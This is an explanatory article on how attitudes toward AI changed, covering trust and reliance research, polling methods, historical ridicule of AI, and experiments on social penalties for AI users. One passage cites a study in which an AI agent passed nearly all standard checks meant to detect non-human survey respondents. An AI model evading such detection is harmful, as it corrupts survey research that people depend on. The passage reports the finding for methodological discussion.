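# How public and expert attitudes toward AI changed: from mockery to everyday use

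## What it means to trust, use or approve of AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds systems to do tasks people associate with human thinking, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or answering a question in ordinary language. Social scientists and pollsters studied attitudes toward it well before November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and let anyone with an internet connection try such a system. There is a lot of research, but it is scattered. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies conducted between 2014 and 2023, but still found a lack of good studies that track attitudes over time.

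The popular account that people used to mock AI and now accept it is hard to test, because mockery and acceptance are not opposite ends of one scale. Mockery can be aimed at what AI can do, as when someone laughs at a chatbot for botching a sum, or at a colleague for using it. A person who has "accepted" AI may use it every morning only because an employer expects it. Mockery could therefore fade and use could grow without anybody coming to like AI or believe its answers.

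At least five things can move separately:

| What can change | What it concerns | A question that gets at it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived capability | How well a person believes AI performs a task | Can AI read an X-ray as well as a doctor? |
| Use | What a person does, and how often | Have you used a chatbot in the past week? |
| Trust in the output | Willingness to depend on an answer that could be wrong | Would you act on its answer without checking? |
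| Approval | Whether AI is good for oneself or for society | Will AI do more good than harm? |
| Trust in the companies | Whether the makers of AI will act competently and honestly | Do you trust AI companies to regulate themselves? |

A nurse could use a chatbot every day and think it writes excellent letters, but still check every drug name it produces, expect AI to damage nursing and distrust the company that sells it. These attitudes are compatible, but a poll on use would count the nurse as an adopter and a poll on AI's effect on society would count them as a critic. "Acceptance" here means only regular use without objection, which implies neither trust nor approval.

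Psychologists have long known that what people think about something does not translate directly into how they feel or what they do. Dreksler and colleagues describe these as the thinking, feeling and acting components of attitudes, and the great majority of the public-opinion questions in their database concern thinking. Polls therefore offer much more evidence about what people believe about AI than about how they behave with it.

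### Trust and trustworthiness

The most widely used definition of trust comes from research on workplaces. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the first party, whether or not the first party can monitor or control the other. By this definition, trust requires having something to lose. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together, and plans to take both, needs to trust it in a way that someone asking for a limerick does not.

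Mayer and colleagues traced trustworthiness to three qualities in the other party: ability, benevolence (wishing the truster well, apart from any profit) and integrity (keeping to principles the truster finds acceptable). Ability is specific to a domain, so a firm may trust a gifted analyst with its figures but not with an important customer. Answers to a poll that asks whether people trust "AI" may likewise not be comparable, since one respondent may be thinking of spelling and another of surgery. People also differ in how readily they trust others in general, before knowing anything about them, which helps explain how someone who has never used AI can still have a view on trusting it.

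According to Mayer and colleagues, people trust when they perceive these qualities. When someone can check a tool's answers against the truth, it is better to use "trustworthiness" only for how far the tool deserves trust, whatever anyone believes. Much of the research is meant to measure the gap between trust and trustworthiness.

Their paper also gives a reason to treat use as weak evidence of trust. An employee may distrust a colleague but cooperate anyway, because a manager would punish any betrayal or because there is nobody else to work with. To an observer, this looks like trust. Similarly, an office worker may use a chatbot without trusting it, because they were told to and a supervisor checks every line.

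The model was about people, and its definition of trust assumes another party that seems to act of its own will. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) adapted the model to machines such as autopilots and factory controllers. It defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. It replaced ability, integrity and benevolence with performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). With AI, purpose depends on the company behind the product, but trust in a product can still differ from trust in its maker. The paper cites research on offices in which trust in a supervisor depended on the supervisor's perceived ability, integrity and benevolence, while trust in the organisation depended on its perceived support and justice.

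Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness, which is close to an intention, while Lee and See define it as an attitude, which comes earlier in a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour. The difference matters little for reading evidence about AI, and both definitions fit a plain working sense of trust as a person's willingness to depend on a tool for something that matters, when the tool could fail. Reliance is the behaviour at the end of the chain, such as accepting, checking or ignoring the tool's output. Lee and See describe operators who trust an automatic system and mean to use it but have no time to switch it on, and others for whom switching it on is more trouble than it is worth. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance, so a change in reliance need not come from a change in trust.

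### When trust is well placed

Too much trust in automation can cause problems, as can too little. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined four terms for how people deal with automation. "Use" is an operator's choice to switch a system on or off. "Misuse" is over-reliance, which leads people to stop monitoring the system or to make biased decisions. "Disuse" is neglect of a system that could help, which they said was commonly caused by false alarms. "Abuse" is the automation of a job by designers and managers without regard to the effect on the people who must work with the result.

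Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. A campaign to raise trust would have helped at the mills but worsened the problem on the ship.

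Lee and See describe well-placed trust by its calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is how well a person's trust matches what the system can do; they call too much trust overtrust and too little distrust. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. If someone trusts a tool that is right 60 percent of the time about as much as one that is right 95 percent of the time, their trust has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A user whose trust is highly specific might rely on a chatbot to summarise a contract but not to count its clauses, or might trust it less on questions about last week's news.

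Calibration gets most of the attention, perhaps because it is the easiest of the three to express as one number. But a single number can leave out most of what matters, as a small invented example shows.

### A worked example

A tool answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user accepts 90 of its answers, of which 75 are right and 15 are wrong. The user rejects the other 10 and answers those questions alone, getting 6 right.

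The tool gave 20 wrong answers and the user accepted 15 of them, so over-reliance (accepting wrong output) is 75 percent. The tool gave 80 right answers and the user rejected 5, so under-reliance (rejecting right output) is about 6 percent. The final score is 81, made up of the 75 right answers the user accepted from the tool and 6 of the user's own.

| What the user does | Right answers taken from the tool | Right answers of the user's own | Final score |
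|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything alone | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Rejects 10 answers at random (on average) | 72 | 6 | 78 |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| The user in the example | 75 | 6 | 81 |
| Rejects only the 20 wrong answers | 80 | 12 | 92 |

Judged by overall trust, this user looks sensible. They accept 90 percent of the output of a tool that is right 80 percent of the time, which is a little generous but far from blind faith. The tool also helps them a great deal, since they would score 60 alone. But their own judgement adds only one point to the 80 they would get by accepting everything, when it could have added 12. They lost 9 of the other 11 points by accepting 15 wrong answers, because they would have got 9 of those questions right themselves. They lost the remaining 2 by rejecting 5 right answers and then getting 2 of those questions wrong. Over-reliance therefore loses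 far more points here than under-reliance, but a warning to "trust the tool less" would help only if the extra rejections fell on the wrong answers.

The acceptance rate alone cannot show whether people rejected right or wrong answers. The score would have been 86 if all 10 rejected answers had been wrong, and 76 if all 10 had been right. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more extreme example, in which an AI is right 66.7 percent of the time and people follow it 66.7 percent of the time. Their joint accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3 to 100 percent, depending on which recommendations people override.

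The example is optimistic in assuming that the user is right 60 percent of the time even on questions the tool gets wrong. If the same questions are hard for both, the ceiling falls below 92. The example also treats every mistake as equally serious, which a doctor would not. The 15 accepted errors are 75 percent of the tool's errors but 15 percent of all its answers. Either figure could be published as the rate of over-reliance, so readers need to check the denominator.

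There is a further difficulty, which the example leaves out. When a user accepts a right answer, the user may have taken the tool's advice or may have known the answer already. For this reason *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance only over cases of disagreement:

reliance = Pr(final choice = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ human's recommendation)

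In words, it is the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree. To find those cases, experimenters usually ask for an answer first, then show the AI's advice, then let the person revise. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two simpler measures that this procedure also allows. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's. Weight of advice, used for numerical estimates, is how far a person moves from their first guess toward the AI's advice. Someone who guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has moved half the way, a weight of 0.5. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was good.

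*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI at the right moments. People may give high ratings to a system that agrees with them, and may depend on one they do not trust because they have to. The more exact measures in the review track how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who start out right reject bad advice. However, 20 of the 22 studies tested novices, mostly members of the public or paid online workers, often on tasks unrelated to their expertise. The results are good evidence about how people handle advice in general, but weaker evidence about how a radiologist or an engineer handles it at work.

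### How to read the surveys

Experiments of this sort involve a few hundred people at a time. The evidence for whole populations comes from polls, and the first thing to check in a poll is how respondents were recruited. In a probability sample, the pollster picks people at random, for instance by drawing home addresses from a postal list and writing to them. In an opt-in sample, people volunteer, often through an advertisement or a website that pays for completed surveys. *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, a 2023 study by the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, put the same questions to six samples of about 5,000 adults each and compared the answers with 28 benchmarks from official sources. The average error was 2.6 percentage points for the three randomly recruited samples and 5.8 for the three opt-in samples. For adults under 30, the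 opt-in error rose to 11.2 points.

Much of that error seems to come from people who click through surveys for the reward and tend to answer "yes" to anything. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, put trap questions to 11,114 opt-in respondents. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6 percent said they used a social network that Mercer had made up. "Have you used an AI chatbot?" is also a yes-or-no question, so an opt-in poll could easily overstate use, especially among young adults, because bogus respondents often pose as them. AI agents may add to the error. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one that passed 99.8 percent of standard checks for inattentive or non-human respondents. But Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to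 Westwood*, object that nobody has shown such agents operating in real survey panels on a scale that matters.

Randomly recruited samples can also be unrepresentative. All three in Pew Research Center's comparison overstated 2020 voter turnout by 8 or 9 percentage points, which suggests that people active in public life are also more willing to answer surveys. It is hard to know whether these people are also more enthusiastic or more worried about AI.

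In late 2025, the polling company Gallup interviewed 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom to test draft questions for a worldwide survey. Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* reports that most took "AI" to mean chatbots and left out things like search tools and smart home devices. This makes polls from different years harder to compare, because respondents in 2021, before ChatGPT, are very unlikely to have had the same thing in mind. Many interviewees also resisted choosing between "hopeful" and "worried". One woman in India called herself 70 percent hopeful and 30 percent worried, and a participant in the United Kingdom was calm about their own prospects but uneasy about jobs for people starting their careers. Gallup dropped the either-or question and asked about each feeling separately.

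A poll's results can depend as much on whether it offers a middle answer as on the subject of the question. Suzer Gurtekin (2022), in *Effect of Branching Middle Responses in Dichotomous Polar Scales in Web Surveys*, notes that between 11 and 49 percent of people in telephone surveys choose a middle option when offered one but would not have volunteered it. Some of them hold a balanced view, but *Middle alternatives revisited* suggests that others may say "neither" to mean "I don't know". Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, points out that 37 percent took the middle answer in a recent Pew poll on AI, while 9 percent chose the positive one. If Pew had forced a choice, the positive share could have been anywhere between 9 and 46 percent with no change in anyone's opinion. Two polls with different answer options therefore cannot show a trend between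 them, and a trend is most reliable when one pollster has kept the same wording and options throughout.

A trend in the overall figure may mislead about individuals. Most polls on AI are repeated cross-sections, in which the pollster puts the same question to a new sample each time. A panel study goes back to the same people. Pollsters also use "panel" for any standing pool of respondents, and Pew Research Center notes in its guide to survey questions that members of such pools come and go. Suppose that 20 people in 100 use AI, and 16 of them trust its answers. A year later 60 use it: the original 20, whose views haven't changed, and 40 newcomers, of whom 10 trust it. Trust among users has fallen from 80 percent to 43, though no one has lost trust. Two cross-sections of users would suggest disillusionment, but a panel study would show that more doubtful people had started to use AI.

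Surveys also tend to find that people who use AI more trust it more. Using AI may build trust, but people who already trust a tool are more likely to try it, and those it disappoints are more likely to stop, so the remaining users are disproportionately satisfied. A third factor, such as youth or a technical job, could raise both use and trust. Research on older machines has the same ambiguity. Lee and See cite a 1996 study by Riley in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. Experience may have increased the pilots' trust, or people who are comfortable with machines may be more likely to become pilots. A panel study can at least show whether trust rose before or after use. To rule out a third factor, researchers need an experiment that gives the tool to a random half of the participants and then compares trust between the two halves.

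## Ridicule of AI and of the people who use it

The history of mockery of AI has to come from dated papers, books, interviews and headlines whose writers laughed at AI or at somebody who believed in it, because no polling organisation has asked the public about such mockery in the same words over several decades. These texts show what people found ridiculous at the time, and it is often possible to check whether they had a point. But they overrepresent the jokes that people still repeat, and they cannot show how many others agreed, so nobody can say how common mockery was in 1970 or 2010. The evidence for the last few years is better because psychologists and economists have run experiments on how people judge someone who uses AI.

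### Early programs and their critics

People were more inclined to believe in the first famous chatbot than to mock it. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published a description of ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations and in its best-known role imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA searched the user's sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it and fitted the pieces into a ready-made reply, replacing "my" with "your". Someone who typed that they were unhappy might get a question about how long they had been unhappy, though the program contained no information about what unhappiness is. When it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on".

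Weizenbaum expected people to be less impressed by a program once they understood it. In his 1966 paper on ELIZA, he wrote that they then move it "from the shelf marked 'intelligent' to that reserved for curios". But ten years later, in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he described how his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room when she tried it. Some psychiatrists believed that such programs could develop into an almost automatic form of therapy. Weizenbaum concluded that a short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

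Weizenbaum, ELIZA's inventor, was himself the sceptic, and he was right that the program understood nothing, since he had designed it to work that way. Researchers now use the term "ELIZA effect" for the habit of reading human understanding into a program's output. However, the evidence about ELIZA's users is mostly Weizenbaum's own recollection, and nobody counted how many of them took the program seriously. The episode is still hard to reconcile with the view that everyone mocked AI until it worked.

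The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was a more typical critic. In 1965 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published his *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, which compared AI researchers to alchemists. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, had predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Dreyfus pointed out that programs still could not play even amateur chess, and that a ten-year-old had beaten one of them.

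In 1967 Dreyfus lost a game to Mac Hack, a chess program written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and AI researchers mocked him in turn. A newsletter in the field ran a headline about the machine that could beat Dreyfus, and Seymour Papert of MIT joked in a long rebuttal that Dreyfus could not play chess either. Dreyfus protested that he had described the programs of 1965 and had never said that computers would always play badly.

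His description was accurate when he wrote it, but he underestimated how soon programs would play decent chess. Within two years, Mac Hack had become the first program to enter human tournaments and earn a chess rating. Beating an amateur was still a long way from winning the world championship, which Simon and Newell had predicted a computer would do by 1968. IBM's Deep Blue became the first computer to beat the reigning champion in a match when it defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997, about thirty years later than they had predicted.

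### The AI effect

By the time computers played chess well, many people had stopped regarding chess as a sign of intelligence. This pattern, in which a task stops counting as intelligence once a machine does it, is usually called the AI effect. Pamela McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think*, her history of the field, that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as playing good checkers, critics responded, "that's not thinking". In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet.

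Hofstadter's changes of mind about AI are unusually well documented. In 1979 he guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might get bored of chess and prefer to talk about poetry. In 1996, after Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. In 2022 he wrote in *The Economist* that he and a colleague had asked GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, nonsense questions such as when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time. GPT-3 replied to that one with a date in 2016. Hofstadter called its answers "cluelessly clueless". A year later, after trying newer models, he said in an interview that AI's progress terrified him and had undermined some of his core beliefs about the mind.

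The AI effect could mean that people change what counts as intelligence because they want human intelligence to remain special, or that they learn something about the task. Before Deep Blue, nobody knew whether championship chess required general intelligence. Deep Blue showed that a machine could win by searching some 200 million positions a second, though it could do nothing else. Hofstadter's remark in 1996 seems to me a reasonable response to that discovery.

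To tell the two apart, researchers would need to ask people in advance what a machine must do to count as intelligent, and then check whether they stuck to their answers. The anecdotes don't include this kind of check, but they do suggest a problem for polls. Someone can notice every new thing AI does and still give the same answer each year when asked whether it is "really" intelligent.

### Parrots, glue, slop and clankers

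The best-known phrase for belittling chatbots, "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance), comes from an academic paper. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors argued that large language models combine sequences of words according to how often they occur together, without reference to meaning. The paper also warned about the energy the models use and the prejudices they absorb from their training text. People soon used the phrase as a put-down, and in December 2022 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, joked that he was a stochastic parrot too.

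The weakness was easy to demonstrate at the time, as Hofstadter showed with his questions to GPT-3. Whether language models understand anything is still in dispute, partly because philosophers disagree about what understanding is. But many people took "parrot" to imply that a model can only repeat or shuffle what it has read, which now looks wrong because language models have proved theorems that no human had proved.

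In May 2024, people mocked specific answers from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google had just begun to show above ordinary search results in the United States. A user who searched for help with cheese sliding off pizza was told to mix non-toxic glue into the sauce. Other users traced this advice to a joke posted on the forum Reddit eleven years earlier. Another summary repeated advice from the satirical newspaper *The Onion* to eat a small rock every day.

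These errors were real. The system had repeated jokes from actual web pages as fact. Google admitted that some summaries had been odd or wrong, and it restricted the use of satire and forum posts. It also said that many of the circulating screenshots were fake. Viral screenshots do not show how often a system fails, because people rarely share ordinary answers. By July 2025, Google was reporting more than 2 billion monthly users of AI Overviews. The summaries appear automatically, so many of these users never chose them, and the figure is poor evidence that people had forgiven the earlier errors.

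The programmer Simon Willison helped to popularise the word "slop" in May 2024 as a name for unwanted AI-generated content, on the model of "spam". In December 2025 the American dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster made it the word of the year, defining it as low-quality digital content, usually mass-produced with AI. The word is largely a complaint about the people who publish such material and the platforms that spread it. Better models may not end the complaint, because they also make it easier to produce more of the material.

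"Clanker" began as an insult for robots in the *Star Wars* series and spread on social media in the summer of 2025 as a mock slur for robots and AI. US senator Ruben Gallego used it to promote a bill that would let customer service callers ask for a human. Many of the jokes were short comic videos set in a future where people despise robots, and some borrowed so heavily from racist humour that other users objected. The word doesn't refer to any particular failure, and people can use it against a machine because it works well enough to replace an employee.

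Dreyfus's criticism and the pizza jokes were about AI's mistakes, whereas "slop" and "clanker" are mostly about AI being where people don't want it. These few famous cases are only limited evidence that ridicule has shifted from AI's incompetence to its unwelcome presence, and people still share screenshots of silly answers. But complaints about AI's presence won't necessarily stop when AI improves.

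### How people judge someone who uses AI

Experimenters can measure disapproval of AI users more directly by describing the same person or work to two random groups, mentioning AI to only one, and comparing the ratings. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) did this in four experiments with more than 4,400 participants, reported in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*. Dolan (2025) describes each experiment in *People who use AI may pay a social price*.

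In the first experiment, 497 people imagined using either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard tool at work. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to see them as lazier, more replaceable and less competent, and were less willing to tell anyone about the tool. The second experiment suggested that these expectations were accurate. Its 1,215 participants read about employees who had help from AI, help from another source or no help, and rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than the other two groups. The employee's age, sex and occupation made no difference to the ratings.

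In the third experiment, 1,718 people acted as hiring managers and chose between candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never used it. The managers' pay depended on how well their candidate had done a task. Managers who did not use AI tended to pick candidates who did not use it either, while managers who used it often were more likely to pick daily users. In the final experiment, 1,006 participants saw AI users as a worse fit than non-users for manual tasks such as taking notes by hand, but as a slightly better fit for sending personalised emails.

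The evaluators in these experiments were online participants who knew nothing else about the person. Reif told Dolan that the penalty might be weaker for a colleague with a long reputation for hard work. Vignettes like these also let evaluators guess at the quality of the work. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, avoided that problem by showing 1,026 engineers the same computer code in every condition. When the engineers believed that its author had used AI, they rated the author's competence 9 percent lower on average, and the penalty was larger if the author was a woman or an older worker.

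### Doctors, patients and bosses

Doctors also judge colleagues who use AI harshly. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins Medicine, an American hospital system, read about a physician who prescribes a new drug for a patient with diabetes. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the physician's clinical skill at 5.93 when the physician used no AI, 4.99 when the physician used generative AI only to verify the decision, and 3.79 when it was the main tool for the decision.

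The clinicians who thought less of a colleague for using AI still found it mildly useful for accurate assessment. They rated it 4.30 out of 7 on average, and rated a version customised for their own institution 4.96.

Some of this penalty may be sensible inference rather than prejudice. A doctor who lets a chatbot lead a decision hasn't shown that they could make it alone, and the survey took place in August and September 2024, when chatbots were much weaker than they are now. The physician who used AI only as a check is a better test of prejudice, because that physician had already made a decision and was taking an extra precaution. The clinicians still rated this physician almost a point lower than the one who didn't use AI. The participants were volunteers from a mailing list of about 4,000 people at one hospital system, so the size of the penalty could differ elsewhere.

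Patients may react in a similar way. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, asked how the public sees doctors who use AI for diagnosis, treatment or paperwork. In a follow-up study in November 2025, *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, Reis, Choi and colleagues (2026) had 1,030 American adults rate invented advertisements for family doctors. Half saw doctors who said they use AI tools for diagnosis and therapy, and half saw doctors who said they never do.

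Participants rated doctors who used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who advertised that they never use it. They were also less willing to make an appointment with the AI users or follow their treatment plans, and more likely to want a second opinion. The doctor's age, sex and race made little difference. Some participants may have seen never using AI as a selling point, so the gap could reflect approval of doctors who avoid AI as well as disapproval of those who use it.

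*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on trust in people who use AI, as distinct from trust in the tool. Ober (2025) gives some of the results in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Students trusted a professor 16 percent less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18 percent less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 percent less. Softer wording, such as a note that a human had reviewed the output, did not remove the effect. Trust fell even further when somebody else exposed the AI use.

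The same two researchers, Schilke and Reimann, looked for an explanation in their 2026 paper *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* In the main experiment, 94 people imagined working in a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Those who saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT trusted him less (an average of 2.38, against 2.81 for the others). They also thought his way of working was less typical for the setting, and saw him as less committed and less authentic. Another experiment with the same design produced the same pattern. But a dismissal letter is an unusually personal thing to draft with a chatbot, and 94 people are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely.

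These studies use different scales, so their results are easier to compare using Cohen's d, which is the difference in ratings divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual ratings vary). By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. I calculated the values for the two medical studies below from their published statistics.

| Study | How the person used AI | What participants rated | Penalty (Cohen's d) |
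|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Main tool for a medical decision | Clinical skill | 1.5 |
| Yang and colleagues | Check on a medical decision | Clinical skill | 0.6 |
| Reis and colleagues | Tools for diagnosis and therapy | Competence | 0.5 |
| Reis and colleagues | Tools for diagnosis and therapy | Willingness to make an appointment | 0.6 |
| Reis and colleagues | Tools for diagnosis and therapy | Amount they would pay | 0.2 |
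| Schilke and Reimann | Drafting a dismissal letter | Trust in the director | 0.5 |

Most of the penalties are medium-sized. The exception is the penalty for the doctor who relied on AI for the main decision, the scenario that gave participants the most reason to doubt the person's skill. The amount people would pay also changed much less than their ratings, which may matter because it is easier to express disapproval on a scale than to give up something for it.

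How people judge AI use also depends on the task. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports research by Claessens, Veitch and Everett, which found that people judge others harshly for using AI in social tasks that bind people together, but much less harshly for using it to write code or organise a schedule. Creative work seems to attract a persistent penalty. *Selling Advice* (Lewis, 2026) reprints the summary of 16 experiments by Raj, Berg and Seamans, in which 27,491 participants rated creative writing lower when they believed that AI had produced it. For news articles, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that some ways of disclosing AI use lowered readers' trust and others did not.

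### Paying to punish AI users

People can give ratings without spending any money, so ratings may exaggerate how much they care. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026) tested whether people in the United Kingdom would spend their own money to punish someone for using AI. One group of participants counted emojis in five crowded pictures and could earn a £1 bonus for getting all five right. Some of them could press a button to see a correct answer from a language model.

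A second group of 491 people then received 40 pence each, which they could keep or spend on destroying the bonuses of people who had got every answer right. Each penny they spent destroyed five pence and gained them nothing. Each of them made 13 decisions about people with different levels of AI use, and the researchers carried out one of these decisions, chosen at random. For some decisions, participants knew how often the person had actually used AI, and for others, only what the person had reported.

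| Pictures solved with AI, out of 5 | Share of bonus destroyed, actual use known | Share of bonus destroyed, use self-reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

Participants also destroyed about 10 percent of the bonus of people who had no access to AI, so some were willing to destroy money without provocation. The effect of full AI use is the increase from that 10 percent to 36 percent. The median was only 20 percent, so a minority of harsh punishers pulled up the average. People who said they had not used AI lost slightly more than people who were known not to have used it, presumably because some participants did not believe them.

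This may not show hostility to AI users in general. Destroying 36 pence cost participants only about 7 pence. The task also required effort for no purpose beyond earning the bonus, so pressing a button for the answer looks more like cheating than it would in an office. Participants saw the different levels of AI use in succession, which probably encouraged them to respond to AI use in particular, although the results were similar in the first set of decisions alone.

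In a July 2025 field experiment reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 American freelancers to sort images into categories with the help of AI recommendations. The workers knew that a human resources specialist would evaluate them and that the best performers could return at double the pay. Some knew the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew the evaluator would also see how often they had changed their answer to match the AI's.

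When the evaluator could see this, workers switched to the AI's answer in 26.2 percent of cases instead of 30.5 percent, and their accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 percent. The workers had been told that only expected accuracy on the same AI-assisted task would count, so following good advice should not have hurt them. Telling them that the evaluator had been told of their strong track record made no difference. Their choices about what to emphasise in public feedback suggest they feared seeming to lack confidence in their own judgement.

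Their fear had some basis. Almog later asked returning workers to evaluate each other and paid them according to the other worker's future accuracy. On average, they penalised three extra switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer. Both groups had the same reasons to trust the tool, but the group being watched relied on it less.

*How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* (2026) found that people were less inclined to help colleagues who work with AI. In *The Indirect Disclosure Effect*, people who made images with an AI tool worked with it differently when they expected their audience to find out that they had used AI.

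### Whether the stigma is fading

The stigma may fade as more people use AI themselves. In the hiring experiment by Reif and colleagues, frequent AI users viewed other users more favourably, and Niszczota and Grützner found that regular users of language models increased their punishment less steeply as the other person's AI use rose. Schilke and Reimann expect the loss of trust to shrink once AI use seems typical, because it will then arouse less suspicion. In their 2026 paper, 54 of 130 people already had no concerns about a human resources manager who said she screened job applicants with ChatGPT.

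But Reimann told Ober that trust also fell among people who knew AI well and used it often. Reis and colleagues found a larger penalty among participants under 45, who are probably more familiar with AI than older people, although they had not planned this analysis. Frequent users may also have held their more favourable views before they started using AI.

Measuring a trend would require repeating the same experiment every year, which none of these teams has done. Comparing the different studies can't reliably show a trend either, because the choice of scenario alone can more than double the penalty, as it did among the Johns Hopkins clinicians. Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school, calls it an open question whether the penalty for AI-generated creative writing will persist, diminish or reverse. The recent experiments show that disapproval of AI users was still present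 in late 2025 and that some people would pay a little to act on it, but not that it has become more common or more intense.

### Hidden use and biased surveys

If people expect others to think less of them for using AI, some will hide it, including from pollsters. This is a form of social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make oneself look good. In *Underreporting of AI use*, a 2026 conference paper, Ling, Kale and Imas note that survey estimates of AI use can differ by up to 40 percentage points within the same setting. To test whether embarrassment could be part of the reason, they asked 338 University of Chicago undergraduates about their own AI use and their peers'.

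The University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?* reports that about 60 percent of the undergraduates surveyed said they used AI, but they estimated that about 90 percent of their peers did. Because the students are one another's peers, the two figures should be close if everyone answered honestly and knew what the others did. When the researchers asked other undergraduates to explain the gap, many pointed to shame and the fear of seeming unable to do the work.

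That supports the researchers' explanation but doesn't establish how many students were hiding their use. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, points out that students may overestimate how much others use AI, as they often do with drinking and drugs, because they see chatbots open on other people's laptops and don't notice the students who work without them. The wording may also matter. The Hechinger Report describes the 90 percent as students who believed that the average student uses AI. If 60 percent of students use it, the average student does, and honest, well-informed students could all say so.

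In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, Imas agreed with an interviewer that workers might instead exaggerate their AI use where employers want them to use it. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* reports that 94 percent of American knowledge workers use AI at work, and that about three in four of those surveyed talk about it with their manager and colleagues. Atlassian sells workplace software, so it has an interest in the subject, and people who hide their AI use at work may also hide it in a survey.

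The main danger in comparing polls over time is that the share of users who hide their AI use can change. Suppose that 60 people in 100 use AI and a third of them deny it, so a poll finds 40 users. A few years later the same 60 people use it, but the stigma has faded and only one in ten denies it. The poll now finds 54 users, a rise of 14 percentage points, though nobody has started using AI.

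## American polls from 2021 to 2026

People who hide their AI use from pollsters have less reason to hide how they feel about AI. Since 2021, Pew Research Center has regularly asked American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the full series, the longest of its kind, and breaks it down by age.

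| Year | More concerned | Both equally | More excited | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 43% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 52% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 47% |

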